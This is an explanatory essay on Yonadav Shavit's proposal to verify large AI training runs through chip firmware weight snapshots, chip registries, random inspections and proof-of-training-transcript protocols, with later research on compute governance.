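# Yonadav Shavit's "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" and the verification of AI training through chips

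## The problem, the proposal in outline and what it assumes

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, by Yonadav Shavit (2023), proposes a way to check whether anyone has used large numbers of AI chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules. Shavit wrote it at Harvard University. According to the profile *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Shavit wrote a computer science thesis on the same subject and then joined OpenAI's policy staff. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented in 2022. Training it took about 5.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. To "catch" a Chinchilla is to detect a training run of that size or larger that someone wants to hide.

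A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the finished model behaves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to adjust them. Developers train models on AI chips (Shavit writes "ML chips"), specialised data-centre processors that have very fast links to one another, unlike the graphics cards in gaming computers. Firmware is the low-level software built into such a chip, which runs beneath whatever program the owner loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. It doesn't reveal the data, but it commits the owner to it, because nobody can practically find different data with the same fingerprint.

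### What an inspector cannot see

A large training run is hard to hide because it occupies hundreds or thousands of AI chips for weeks or months, mostly in data centres that belong to sizeable companies or governments. But finding the data centre doesn't show what the training is for, because training a model for a useful purpose takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and the two differ at most in code and data. So rivals who would each prefer to test more carefully, or not to build some kinds of model, cannot tell whether the others are holding back too. A government that cannot tell harmful training from other training may also restrict both. Shavit's example is the American export controls of October 2022, which denied China high-performance chips partly out of concern about weapons and human rights abuses.

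Shavit describes a problem between two parties. The Prover is the company or state that trains models and wants to show that it kept the rules. The Verifier is the government or international body that checks. They may be a domestic company and its regulator, or two states that have signed an agreement. Shavit assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that may gain by cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. The system therefore has to make violations likely to be detected, but not impossible, and it offers no protection against a state that breaks the rules openly and accepts the consequences. The task is still demanding, because Shavit wants the system to withstand government hackers who have physical possession of the chips.

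A Verifier that can learn what happened in a training run can check rules on several things:

- total training compute;
- the training data, for instance whether a text collection contains code for exploiting security holes;
- the training settings, for instance what fraction of the steps used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward);
- the finished model's scores on agreed tests, including tests that allow some further training first.

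Rules can combine these. In Shavit's example, once a model has had more than X FLOP of reinforcement learning on writing code, its developer may not train it beyond performance Y on benchmarks Z. A government could use such rules to require reports or advance approval, ban some runs, or make developers add safety measures. Shavit argues that the expensive part of adding safety measures is often building the safer version, so a developer that has had to build it may then prefer to use it.

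Shavit does not say where X and Y should be set, because the formulas that relate compute to performance could not reliably predict particular abilities, and the question is still open. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and base shared safety standards on it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that developers would promise not to pass common limits until they understood their models better, but Pachocki did not name the first limit or a starting date. This is a performance rule of the kind on Shavit's list, and a Verifier with Shavit's system could in principle check it by running a Prover's reported weights on an agreed body of text.

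### The design as a chain of guarantees

The design has parts in the supply chain, on the chip and in the data centre. Governments keep a registry of who owns each AI chip, so that anyone who attempts a large forbidden run has to use chips the Verifier knows about. At occasional random moments, firmware on those chips takes a weight snapshot, which is a hashed copy of the weights in the chip's memory. The Prover keeps a training transcript, the record of settings, data and intermediate weights, and has to produce one that accounts for each snapshot. The Verifier physically inspects a random sample of chips, so if the Prover suppresses the logs on every chip in a forbidden run, the sample will probably include at least one of them. If the Prover hands over the snapshot instead, a true transcript would expose the violation, and an invented, harmless one would have to pass a check that re-runs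 parts of the training. The Verifier handles only hashes, and the checks on the real data take place on a small isolated cluster that both sides trust. The scheme fails if the Prover has an unregistered stockpile of chips or can produce a convincing fake transcript.

### The arms-control model

Shavit cites two precedents to argue that this is feasible. The first is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. The types of centrifuge that produce uranium for reactors can also produce it for bombs if run for longer and in a different configuration, so the treaty gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the job of verifying what countries did with their nuclear facilities. Shavit credits the arrangement with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 have nuclear power. The second precedent is the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles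 at random in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

The nuclear comparison fits the dual-use problem well but fits poorly once a violation has occurred. Enriched uranium has to be physically stored and moved, whereas model weights are a file that, Shavit accepts, people can copy undetectably. An inspector who proves a violation a month later may therefore be too late to contain it. The START treaty seems the closer match for the incentives, because each side put up with intrusion in order to learn about the other.

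Shavit stresses that the scheme depends on the Prover's continuing consent and calls it non-coercive for that reason. But refusal to cooperate would count as an indication of guilt, as it does in a financial audit. How much this would hurt a state that refused depends on what its rivals are prepared to do. Refusal would not always indicate guilt, since a company might refuse inspection simply to protect trade secrets. This is one reason it matters so much that the design protects confidential information, which removes that reason to refuse.

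If consent is necessary, each party needs a motive. Shavit suggests these:

- The public would gain some oversight of companies that hold large stocks of AI chips, and the security that comes from limits on the most harmful uses.
- Chipmakers and cloud providers might escape sales bans, or even return to closed markets, if Washington and Beijing could agree on permitted uses and verify them.
- AI companies that would rather not build a particular capability would no longer have to build it because a less scrupulous rival might.
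- Governments and militaries could hold to limits with rivals whom they do not trust.

Shavit adds that even a partial group of participants would benefit, because showing restraint makes rivals less uncertain and so less reckless. The chipmakers' motive is the most concrete of the four, but it assumes that export controls are meant to prevent misuse, in which case verification is a good substitute for denying access to chips. A government that uses the controls to keep a competitor behind would give up some of that advantage if it accepted verification instead.

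### Do the most capable models still need large training runs?

The scheme assumes that advanced AI capabilities require large amounts of training compute. Shavit discusses this assumption in an appendix and acknowledges "intense disagreement" about it in the field. Many recent breakthroughs had come from larger models and more data, and the leading firms were still increasing their spending on compute, which supports the assumption. However, developers can often achieve a particular narrow capability with much less compute.

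The most serious challenge since then comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and can use extra computation at the time of use ("inference") to get better results. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, since four tenfold steps at 0.7 each make 2.8. Its training compute would still be below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ord notes that many techniques plateau well before such multipliers, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and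 programming.

Shavit's chips would still record that smaller run, but a limit on training compute would permit it, and a Verifier who lowers the limit to cover it must inspect many more chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging position in the governance literature that training-compute thresholds remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own. That seems right. Shavit's list of rules already goes beyond training compute, so a Verifier could test a model with a generous amount of inference compute before deciding whether it complies.

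Newer data show that pretraining is still improving, despite earlier reports, which Ord also took seriously, that it had stalled. OpenAI published the pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 13 of its models with Pachocki's essay. From these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also concluded from the figures that pretraining had not stalled. However, the figures measure loss and not FLOP, so better data or methods could account for part of the fall.

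Researchers disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. Pachocki holds that most other methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied this question in open models, whose weights anyone can download. With perplexity held constant, their scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading laboratories' closed models.

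That dispute matters less to Shavit's premise than it first appears, because reinforcement learning is also training. It changes weights, and at scale it uses the same AI chips. In *How far can reasoning models scale?*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that if this kind of training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest total training budgets, perhaps within a year, and then slow to their growth rate of about fourfold a year. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, the group expected total training compute to start growing again for similar reasons. A shift of compute from training to use weakens the premise, but a shift from one phase of training to another mostly does not.

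Efficiency is a slower problem. The training compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, although changing the assumptions can move some estimates by close to an order of magnitude. Even at threefold a year, a limit left unchanged for three years would allow models that needed 27 times as much compute when the parties agreed to it. Shavit proposes lowering the limit gradually, and argues that the training runs of greatest concern are those at the frontier. Research at MIT FutureTech gives that argument some support. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains that most of the past decade's efficiency gains come from innovations that help larger training runs more, so developers with little compute benefit least. The premise therefore looks sound for the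 newest and most capable models, but it is much weaker for any fixed level of danger, because reaching that level takes less compute every year.

### Does large-scale training still need specialised chips?

Shavit's second premise depends on the speed of the links between chips. Training a large model means constantly moving large matrices between many chips. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, exchanges data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 64 for the company's RTX 4090 gaming card. Data-centre chips are also generally more energy-efficient, and licence terms often bar gaming cards from data centres. By 2023, research had already suggested that large-scale training on consumer hardware might be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. If it became practical for bad actors, Shavit would fall back on looking for the data centres themselves, regulating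 the high-capacity switches that connect many chips, or fitting consumer chips with similar monitoring.

Training spread over many sites is another worry, and has since become more pressing. Rahman (2026) modelled it in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that it could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training compute, even with clusters too small for any proposed monitoring requirement to cover. The extra cost makes this unattractive at present, but developers facing tight regulation might pay it. Rahman's results are extrapolations. The largest published run with these distributed methods used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than Chinchilla and about a hundredth of what Rahman expects to be feasible.

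This is a bigger problem for rules that depend on spotting large clusters than for Shavit's framework. Rahman's scenarios use data-centre AI chips, which the framework explicitly covers even when they are split across several data centres, because its registry and inspections apply to chips wherever they are. Rahman reaches a similar conclusion, that chip registries, combined with whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work, would make distributed training monitorable again. Monitoring would then depend more on the registry being complete. Rahman's analysis doesn't change Shavit's treatment of consumer cards.

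### What Shavit concedes

The scheme does not cover small training runs, including some that could do serious harm, such as training a vision model for a terrorist's drone. It also does not cover fine-tuning an existing large model, which can take little compute, or stop the weights of a forbidden model from spreading unnoticed and running on consumer cards. A Verifier cannot reliably detect runs below a certain size, because they could be done on consumer hardware or on older chips that lack the necessary security features. Shavit does not regard all of these gaps as defects, because closing them through hardware would mean policing what individuals do on their personal computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds.

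Shavit's last concession is that the design is not ready to build. He presents it as a set of open problems whose solution would be enough to make the system work. If some of them prove unsolvable, the design would need changes or more modest goals.

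## Recording training on chips, and inspecting a sample of them

A large model does not fit in the memory of one AI chip, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards and give each chip one. A shard is a list of millions or billions of numbers, and every training step changes it, so a chip's memory always holds an up-to-date part of the model. Shavit proposes using the shard as a fingerprint of the whole training run.

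### How a chip takes a snapshot

A weight snapshot has four steps:

1. At every tick of the chip's clock there is a tiny probability that the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes it.
2. The chip sends a copy of its shard to the host CPU, the ordinary processor that manages it, and the CPU saves the copy in storage that the Prover controls.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the shard, using a publicly agreed function.
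4. The firmware puts the hash where the Prover cannot change it. It can write the hash to on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, which suits data centres cut off from outside networks. Or the chip can sign the hash and send it to a server that the Verifier trusts, in which case it may not resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.

The Verifier can later use the hash to demand the shard behind it, which the Prover has to account for with a training transcript.

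The timing of the snapshots has to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before a snapshot. Shavit considers letting a trusted server order the snapshots instead, but then the Prover might swap the weights before passing the order on to the chip.

Snapshots also slow training. The chips in a large run work in step, so they may all have to wait while one of them is frozen. In Shavit's examples, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, a run on 10,000 chips would pause 1,000 times a day, or about every 86 seconds. Shavit therefore wants snapshots to be as rare as the inspections allow.

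None of this works if the Prover can install firmware that takes no snapshots. The hardware must reject any firmware without the chipmaker's digital signature, and the chipmaker must sign only versions that keep the log. NVIDIA has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. The chip must also reject older signed versions that lack the logging, and it must confirm remotely, well before any inspection, that the new version is installed. Otherwise the Prover could put off the update until an inspector was due.

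### What the firmware cannot tell

To copy the weights, the firmware needs their location in memory, which differs between training programs. Shavit suggests that the chip could log the regions that supposedly hold the weights, together with the compiled program, so that someone can later compare the program with the Prover's source code. A more intrusive option is to have a server that the Verifier trusts check and sign each program before the chip will run it, much as Apple does with iPhone apps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the problem as an open research challenge and adds that a Prover may disguise where the model and data are.

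Shavit considers it even harder to tell training from other work. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific computing, which the Verifier has no reason to inspect, and a chip has no straightforward way to detect the difference. Running a finished model is easier to handle, because its weights sit in memory and the firmware can take a snapshot of them too. For other work, Shavit suggests that all chips could occasionally save copies of their memory and code, which the Verifier could sort afterwards.

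Software can already do some of this sorting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But those tests took place under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised workloads.

Until a reliable method exists, Shavit accepts that some chips must be exempt. He would also like to exempt some chips used for teaching and small-scale research, where compliance would cost too much. The guarantee covers only the chips the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor, and the Verifier has to press for a larger share over time. I think this is a bigger concession than it sounds. If a company with 100,000 H100s exempted 5% of them, those 5,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a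 year at full speed, nearly 16 times the EU AI Act's threshold.

### The chip registry

The Verifier needs a complete list of chips to draw a fair sample. Shavit's registry links the unique ID of every AI chip to its owner, and it starts at the factories because there are so few. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or smaller, the size that efficient training chips require. The most advanced production is even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

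An international body would count each factory's output, perhaps with continuous video of the key machines. The silicon wafers then go to other plants for cutting and packaging. Those plants are less concentrated, so every shipment would need secure transport, and the last holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. The registry would record the final owner, who would have to report resales and breakages. If a Prover reported losing a large number of chips, the Verifier would investigate.

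The weak point is the chips that companies have already sold. In 2023 Shavit estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of them and warned that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find many of them. The stock is now far larger. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI for a total of 20.2 million AI chips, of which it traced 15.7 million to an owner and found the facilities that house 15%. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power in H100-equivalents rather than counting chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. The number of physical chips is smaller. NVIDIA, for example, had shipped 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, according to a disclosure that Epoch AI cites.

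The total has also grown since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies that chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports growth of 2.6 times in a year. Together these suggest about 31 million by mid-2026. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five chip designers, does not subtract retired chips, and gives most of its estimates a range of about a factor of two.

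A registry also requires much more than tracing computing power to an owner. Epoch AI works from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, which show roughly how much computing power a company owns but don't include the serial numbers an inspector needs to identify individual chips. Still, most owners would be easy to approach. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies held 71% of the total at the end of 2025. According to its *AI chips*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

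Smuggled chips are harder to account for, and the ownership figures leave them out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents, working together at full speed, could perform 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. The chips are probably spread among many buyers, which would make such a training run difficult, but nobody could rule it out using a registry that began with newly made chips.

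Shavit expects older chips to matter less as newer ones overtake them. At the recent growth rate, the chips sold by a given date make up less than 40% of the total a year later. An old stockpile is therefore a poor way to keep up with the frontier. But it can still compute as much as before, so its owner could break a fixed limit until the chips wore out.

### What an inspector does

Chips could report their logs remotely, and Shavit thinks this might deter most Provers. It would not be enough against a government, which could defeat a chip's protections if it had unlimited physical access to the chip. So the Verifier also inspects a random sample of chips in person. An inspector can visit the data centre, or the Prover can remove the storage and other sensitive parts and send the servers to a neutral site, which may suit Provers who do not want foreign inspectors visiting.

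The inspector first checks that the chip's serial number is the one the Verifier asked for. This also tests the registry, because it shows that the Prover has not secretly sold the chip. The inspector then reads the snapshot hashes, which the Verifier compares with the Prover's training transcripts, and examines the logging hardware for signs of tampering.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the Verifier wants to detect training runs above H FLOP. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run doesn't show that the run exceeded H, because the Prover could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H FLOP, since any snapshot from the second H FLOP shows that the run exceeded H. A Verifier who wants the guarantee to begin at the legal limit can set H to half that limit.

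The number of inspections required is:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · (Tₘ/T)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and the other symbols are:

- s: the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- p: the probability of detection that the Verifier wants
- H: the amount of incriminating training to detect, in FLOP
- a: the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day
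- C: the number of chips the Prover owns
- T: the length of the run in days
- Tₘ: the length of a monitoring period in days, which is also the longest delay the Verifier will accept between the end of a run and its detection
- f: the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day

A run of H FLOP over T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). The chance that a chip took at least one snapshot during a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ). Multiplying these two probabilities gives the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The fraction in square brackets in the formula is the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance that they all miss to 1 − p, and the factor Tₘ/T divides them among the monitoring periods. Shavit assumes that the Prover's chips work at full speed. Real runs are less efficient, so they need more chips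 and are easier to catch.

Take Chinchilla, which needs 6,667 days of work by one H100, and a Prover with 1,000 H100s. Over a year the run would occupy only about 19 of them, or 1.8% of the stock. With f = 0.1 and Tₘ = 30, a chip has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot, so each inspection has about a 1.7% chance of success. For p = 0.9 the Verifier needs 132 inspections a year, or 11 a month. (Shavit's caption gives T as 30 days, but the published figures follow from T = 365. With T = 30 the answer would be about 118.)

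Shavit gives these yearly totals for a 90% chance of detection:

| Training run | FLOP | Prover with 1,000 chips | Prover with 100,000 chips | Prover with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

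For a run of a given size, the Verifier always inspects about the same fraction of the stock, and that fraction shrinks as the run grows. The other settings matter less. Raising p from 90% to 99% doubles the number of inspections, while halving the number of snapshots increases it by only about 22%, which seems worthwhile if the pauses prove disruptive.

A Prover who trains for longer on fewer chips exposes each chip to more rounds of sampling. Shavit calculates that training this way lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long. Using more chips for less time spreads the same expected number of snapshots over more chips, which makes an inspector more likely to find one.

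### Inspecting the whole world's chips

Several Provers could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, and a government could force its companies to do so. Shavit proposes that an international Verifier treat all the chips in the world as one stockpile. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

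Shavit intended this as a projection several years ahead, and the world has now reached it. The formula depends on the total computing power of the stock and not on how many chips supply it, so H100-equivalents are the right unit, provided that inspectors sample faster chips proportionately more often. Shavit's imagined stock comes to 30 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the estimate for mid-2026. The same settings give these results for the two recent totals:

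| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Inspections a year, 10²⁵ FLOP run | Inspections a year, 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 20.2 million (end of 2025) | 154,000 | 15,400 |
| 31 million (mid-2026) | 237,000 | 23,700 |

An agency the size of the IAEA could manage any of these. It could not detect a training run as small as Chinchilla's, which would now take about 4.1 million inspections a year worldwide. The workload for any fixed limit grows in proportion to the world's computing power, so after another year of 2.6-fold growth, a limit of 10²⁵ would require more than 600,000 inspections a year. Shavit acknowledges this trend but expects runs near the frontier to remain detectable with few samples.

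### Can the Verifier trust the chips?

All these numbers depend on the assumption that an inspected chip will reveal the Prover's violation, either through a snapshot or through signs of tampering. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough for this. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware, although some products, such as iPhones, have become much harder to break. Chipmakers have commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would also depend on chips whose designers or manufacturers it does not trust.

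Flaws in the hardware itself are especially troublesome because the maker usually cannot repair them after production. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips NVIDIA shipped in 2023, which would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. At the same price, replacing the 7 million chips NVIDIA had shipped by October 2025 would cost $210 billion.

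Shavit concedes that a determined Prover can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the tampering afterwards. Most attacks on hardware require physical damage that is nearly impossible to hide, particularly if the chip's packaging shows when someone has opened it. Ansari likewise argues that the standard should be that tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections, rather than that it is impossible. If inspectors recognised a tampered chip only half the time, the Verifier could compensate by inspecting a sample about twice as large.

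But this reply only covers attacks that leave a mark. If the Prover exploits a flaw through software, or the supplier has built in a way to switch off the logging, the chip may look untouched, and more inspections will not help. Shavit recommends open-source designs for the security components, so that each side can look for hidden weaknesses, but leaves a full solution to supply-chain attacks outside the paper's scope. Baker and colleagues allow that existing features might prove secure enough, but they expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have design flaws that nobody can repair. They therefore also consider separate monitoring devices outside the chip.

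## Proving which training run produced a snapshot

A chip's log gives the Verifier only a hash of a shard of the model's weights, and even the shard doesn't help much on its own. The Verifier can't tell from one shard what the other shards contain, how many there are, how long the training lasted, or what data it used.

Shavit argues that the shard still identifies the run. Training is nearly deterministic, so the same settings, random seed and data, in the same order, produce almost the same weights. Two different runs are also very unlikely to produce the same shard by chance, because a shard of a million weights could take 2^1,000,000 different values even after rounding every weight to a single bit. For each snapshot, the Prover must supply a training transcript containing the settings and seed, the data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model's weights saved at intervals).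 If only the true transcript can account for the shard, the Prover has to reveal the run. Shavit calls this plausible but does not claim to have proved it.

### Why the Verifier cannot simply repeat the training

The obvious check is to repeat the whole run and see whether the shard appears. Shavit gives four reasons why this would not work:

- The Prover would probably refuse to show the Verifier its data, weights and settings.
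- Repeating every run would take as much computing as all the original runs together.
- Hardware noise makes two repetitions of the same run drift gradually apart.
- The Prover may be able to write a false transcript that yields exactly the right shard. The simplest one claims that the shard is the random starting point and that no training had happened yet.

The last problem is the most serious, because even a perfect repetition would confirm a false transcript of that kind.

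Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, deals with the cost and the noise. Its purpose was to settle who owns a model, on the reasoning that only the real developer would have the transcript. The Verifier first checks that the starting weights look random, then chooses several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints that are k training steps apart. For each pair, the Verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, runs the k steps on the data that the transcript lists for them, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The segment passes if

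‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

Here Wᵢ₊ₖ is the checkpoint the Prover reported and W′ᵢ₊ₖ is the one the Verifier obtained. The left side is the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights, and ε is a tolerance that allows for hardware noise over k steps. Re-running 5 segments out of 100 takes the Verifier about 5% of the compute used in the original training. Later papers showed that forged transcripts could pass the original check.

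### A harder version of the problem

Shavit needs a stronger guarantee, which he calls proof-of-training-transcript. The Prover must show that the transcript it reported, or one very close to it, produced the snapshot. A protocol for this specifies how the Prover trains and reports, and how the Verifier checks the report. The protocol must accept a true transcript with high probability. A transcript counts as a forgery if its data or settings differ from the true ones by more than a set amount.

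Shavit rates such a protocol by J, the most computing time the Verifier's check can take, and F, the time a forger must spend to have a good chance of passing. A useful protocol has a low J and a very high F.

Forgers have two advantages in Shavit's setting that they lack in proof-of-learning. In a dispute over ownership, the forger is an outsider who has the finished weights and the training data but not the data's order, and who gains nothing if the forgery costs more than honest training. Shavit's forger carried out the run, so it has the true transcript to work from. It may also be willing to spend more than the run cost, since a state that badly wants a forbidden model might pay double to keep it secret.

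The Verifier also sees only one shard, so a forger could try to invent the rest of the model around it. Shavit argues informally that this would not be much easier, because the invented layers would need a believable training history that also fits the real shard.

### Making false transcripts harder to write

Shavit's first defence is to require every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that the Verifier can regenerate them later. Without this rule, a Prover could keep every reported run below a limit on training compute by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the final weights of the last. A developer who continues training an existing model would presumably have to attach the earlier transcript.

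The Prover can also commit to its data and settings before training begins. The chip's firmware would log a hash of them, which proves that the commitment came before the snapshot. When it commits, the Prover cannot know what the weights will be at a random later moment, so it cannot choose false data that would lead to them.

A third defence is for the Verifier to keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The Prover then has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face, which may deter cheating even if no single test is conclusive. Secret tests are in some tension with confidentiality, however, because a Prover will want to know what programs will run on its data.

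Advance commitment fits poorly with reinforcement learning, where much of the training data comes from the model's own attempts at a task and so does not exist when the run begins. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the method to such training. This gap matters more now than in 2023 because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning.

### What Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested

Later the same year, Shavit took up part of the problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), which defines proof-of-training-data as any protocol by which a developer can convince a Verifier of the data that produced a set of weights. The protocol must, with high probability, accept honest developers and reject any false dataset that a forger could feasibly construct. This is somewhat easier than Shavit's original problem, which also covers the settings.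 The paper assumes that the Verifier may see all the data and the full weights.

The protocol has to establish that the reported data really lead to the weights, and that no other dataset would do so through honest training. For the second requirement, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the Prover chooses so that it can repeat an experiment with different seeds. The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes s, so a Prover that edits the dataset afterwards gets a new order that doesn't match its existing checkpoints.

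The test for the first requirement relies on a model briefly memorising the data it has just trained on. Memorisation is measured as the model's average loss on text it has not trained on, minus its loss on a particular training item. This value tends to be highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the item, and then falls. A Verifier can therefore check, without retraining, whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that supposedly came just before it. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute.

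The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The team trained it on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the OpenWebText collection, in 18,000 steps, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then simulated four kinds of false transcript:

| False transcript | What they tried | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs presented as one | A switch to another run after the ninth checkpoint | The weights jumped abruptly, and the model had no memory of the earlier data |
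| Invented checkpoints | Blends of the fifth checkpoint and a final one | The loss curve looked normal, but the memorisation test exposed them with 1% of the data |
| Undeclared extra data | 50% more of the same kind of text, or 5% of computer code, in one segment | The memorisation test found nothing, but the weights changed unusually far, and re-running the segment revealed the addition |
| Declared data left out | 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The memorisation test distinguished all three from honest training, across 20 random seeds |

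The team also examined public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, trained on a text collection called the Pile. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for use on frontier models. The test for missing data worked poorly on the smallest model. The memorisation effect weakened towards the end of training.

Choi and colleagues describe their tests as a first proposal that is not provably robust. The checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so they could miss a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They could also miss very small direct changes to the weights. A Prover might disguise a violation by misreporting a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, or by combining several attacks. The seed-based defence does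 not work for reinforcement learning.

The experiments were also small. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the GPT-2 run took about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Chinchilla took nearly 90,000 times as much.

### More constraints on the forger

By July 2025 the list of possible constraints had grown, but no one had proved that any set of them was enough, and Baker and colleagues consider it unclear which would suffice. They add, for example, that the Verifier could require the Prover's gradients (the calculated directions in which to adjust the weights) to be reproducible. It could also check whether the checkpoints improve at the rate expected from known scaling trends, or tie the training to a value it supplies partway through, so that the Prover cannot have produced the later results beforehand.

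They also identify dishonest training code as a threat, which the 2023 experiments did not directly address. A program could appear to train a model while only copying in weights that the Prover computed earlier, and re-running it would reproduce the expected result every time. They propose requiring the code to have the structure of ordinary training, with separate functions for calculating the loss, the gradient and the update, and isolating those functions from one another.

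Perhaps their most useful suggestion is to limit the computing power available to the forger. If the Verifier can account for nearly all the work done on a Prover's chips, the Prover has little computing power left for a forgery. That would remove one of the forger's two advantages and bring the problem closer to proof-of-learning. But the argument is partly circular, because accounting for the chips' work depends on checking that the declared training runs are genuine. The limit would also be weaker if the Verifier exempted some chips from monitoring, as Shavit's design allows.

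### Repeating training exactly

Researchers have made clearer progress on hardware noise. Computers round the result of almost every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips use different orders. A verifier can tolerate small differences, but this also leaves room for small violations. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed these differences across three types of NVIDIA graphics card and exactly replicated the training of a GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

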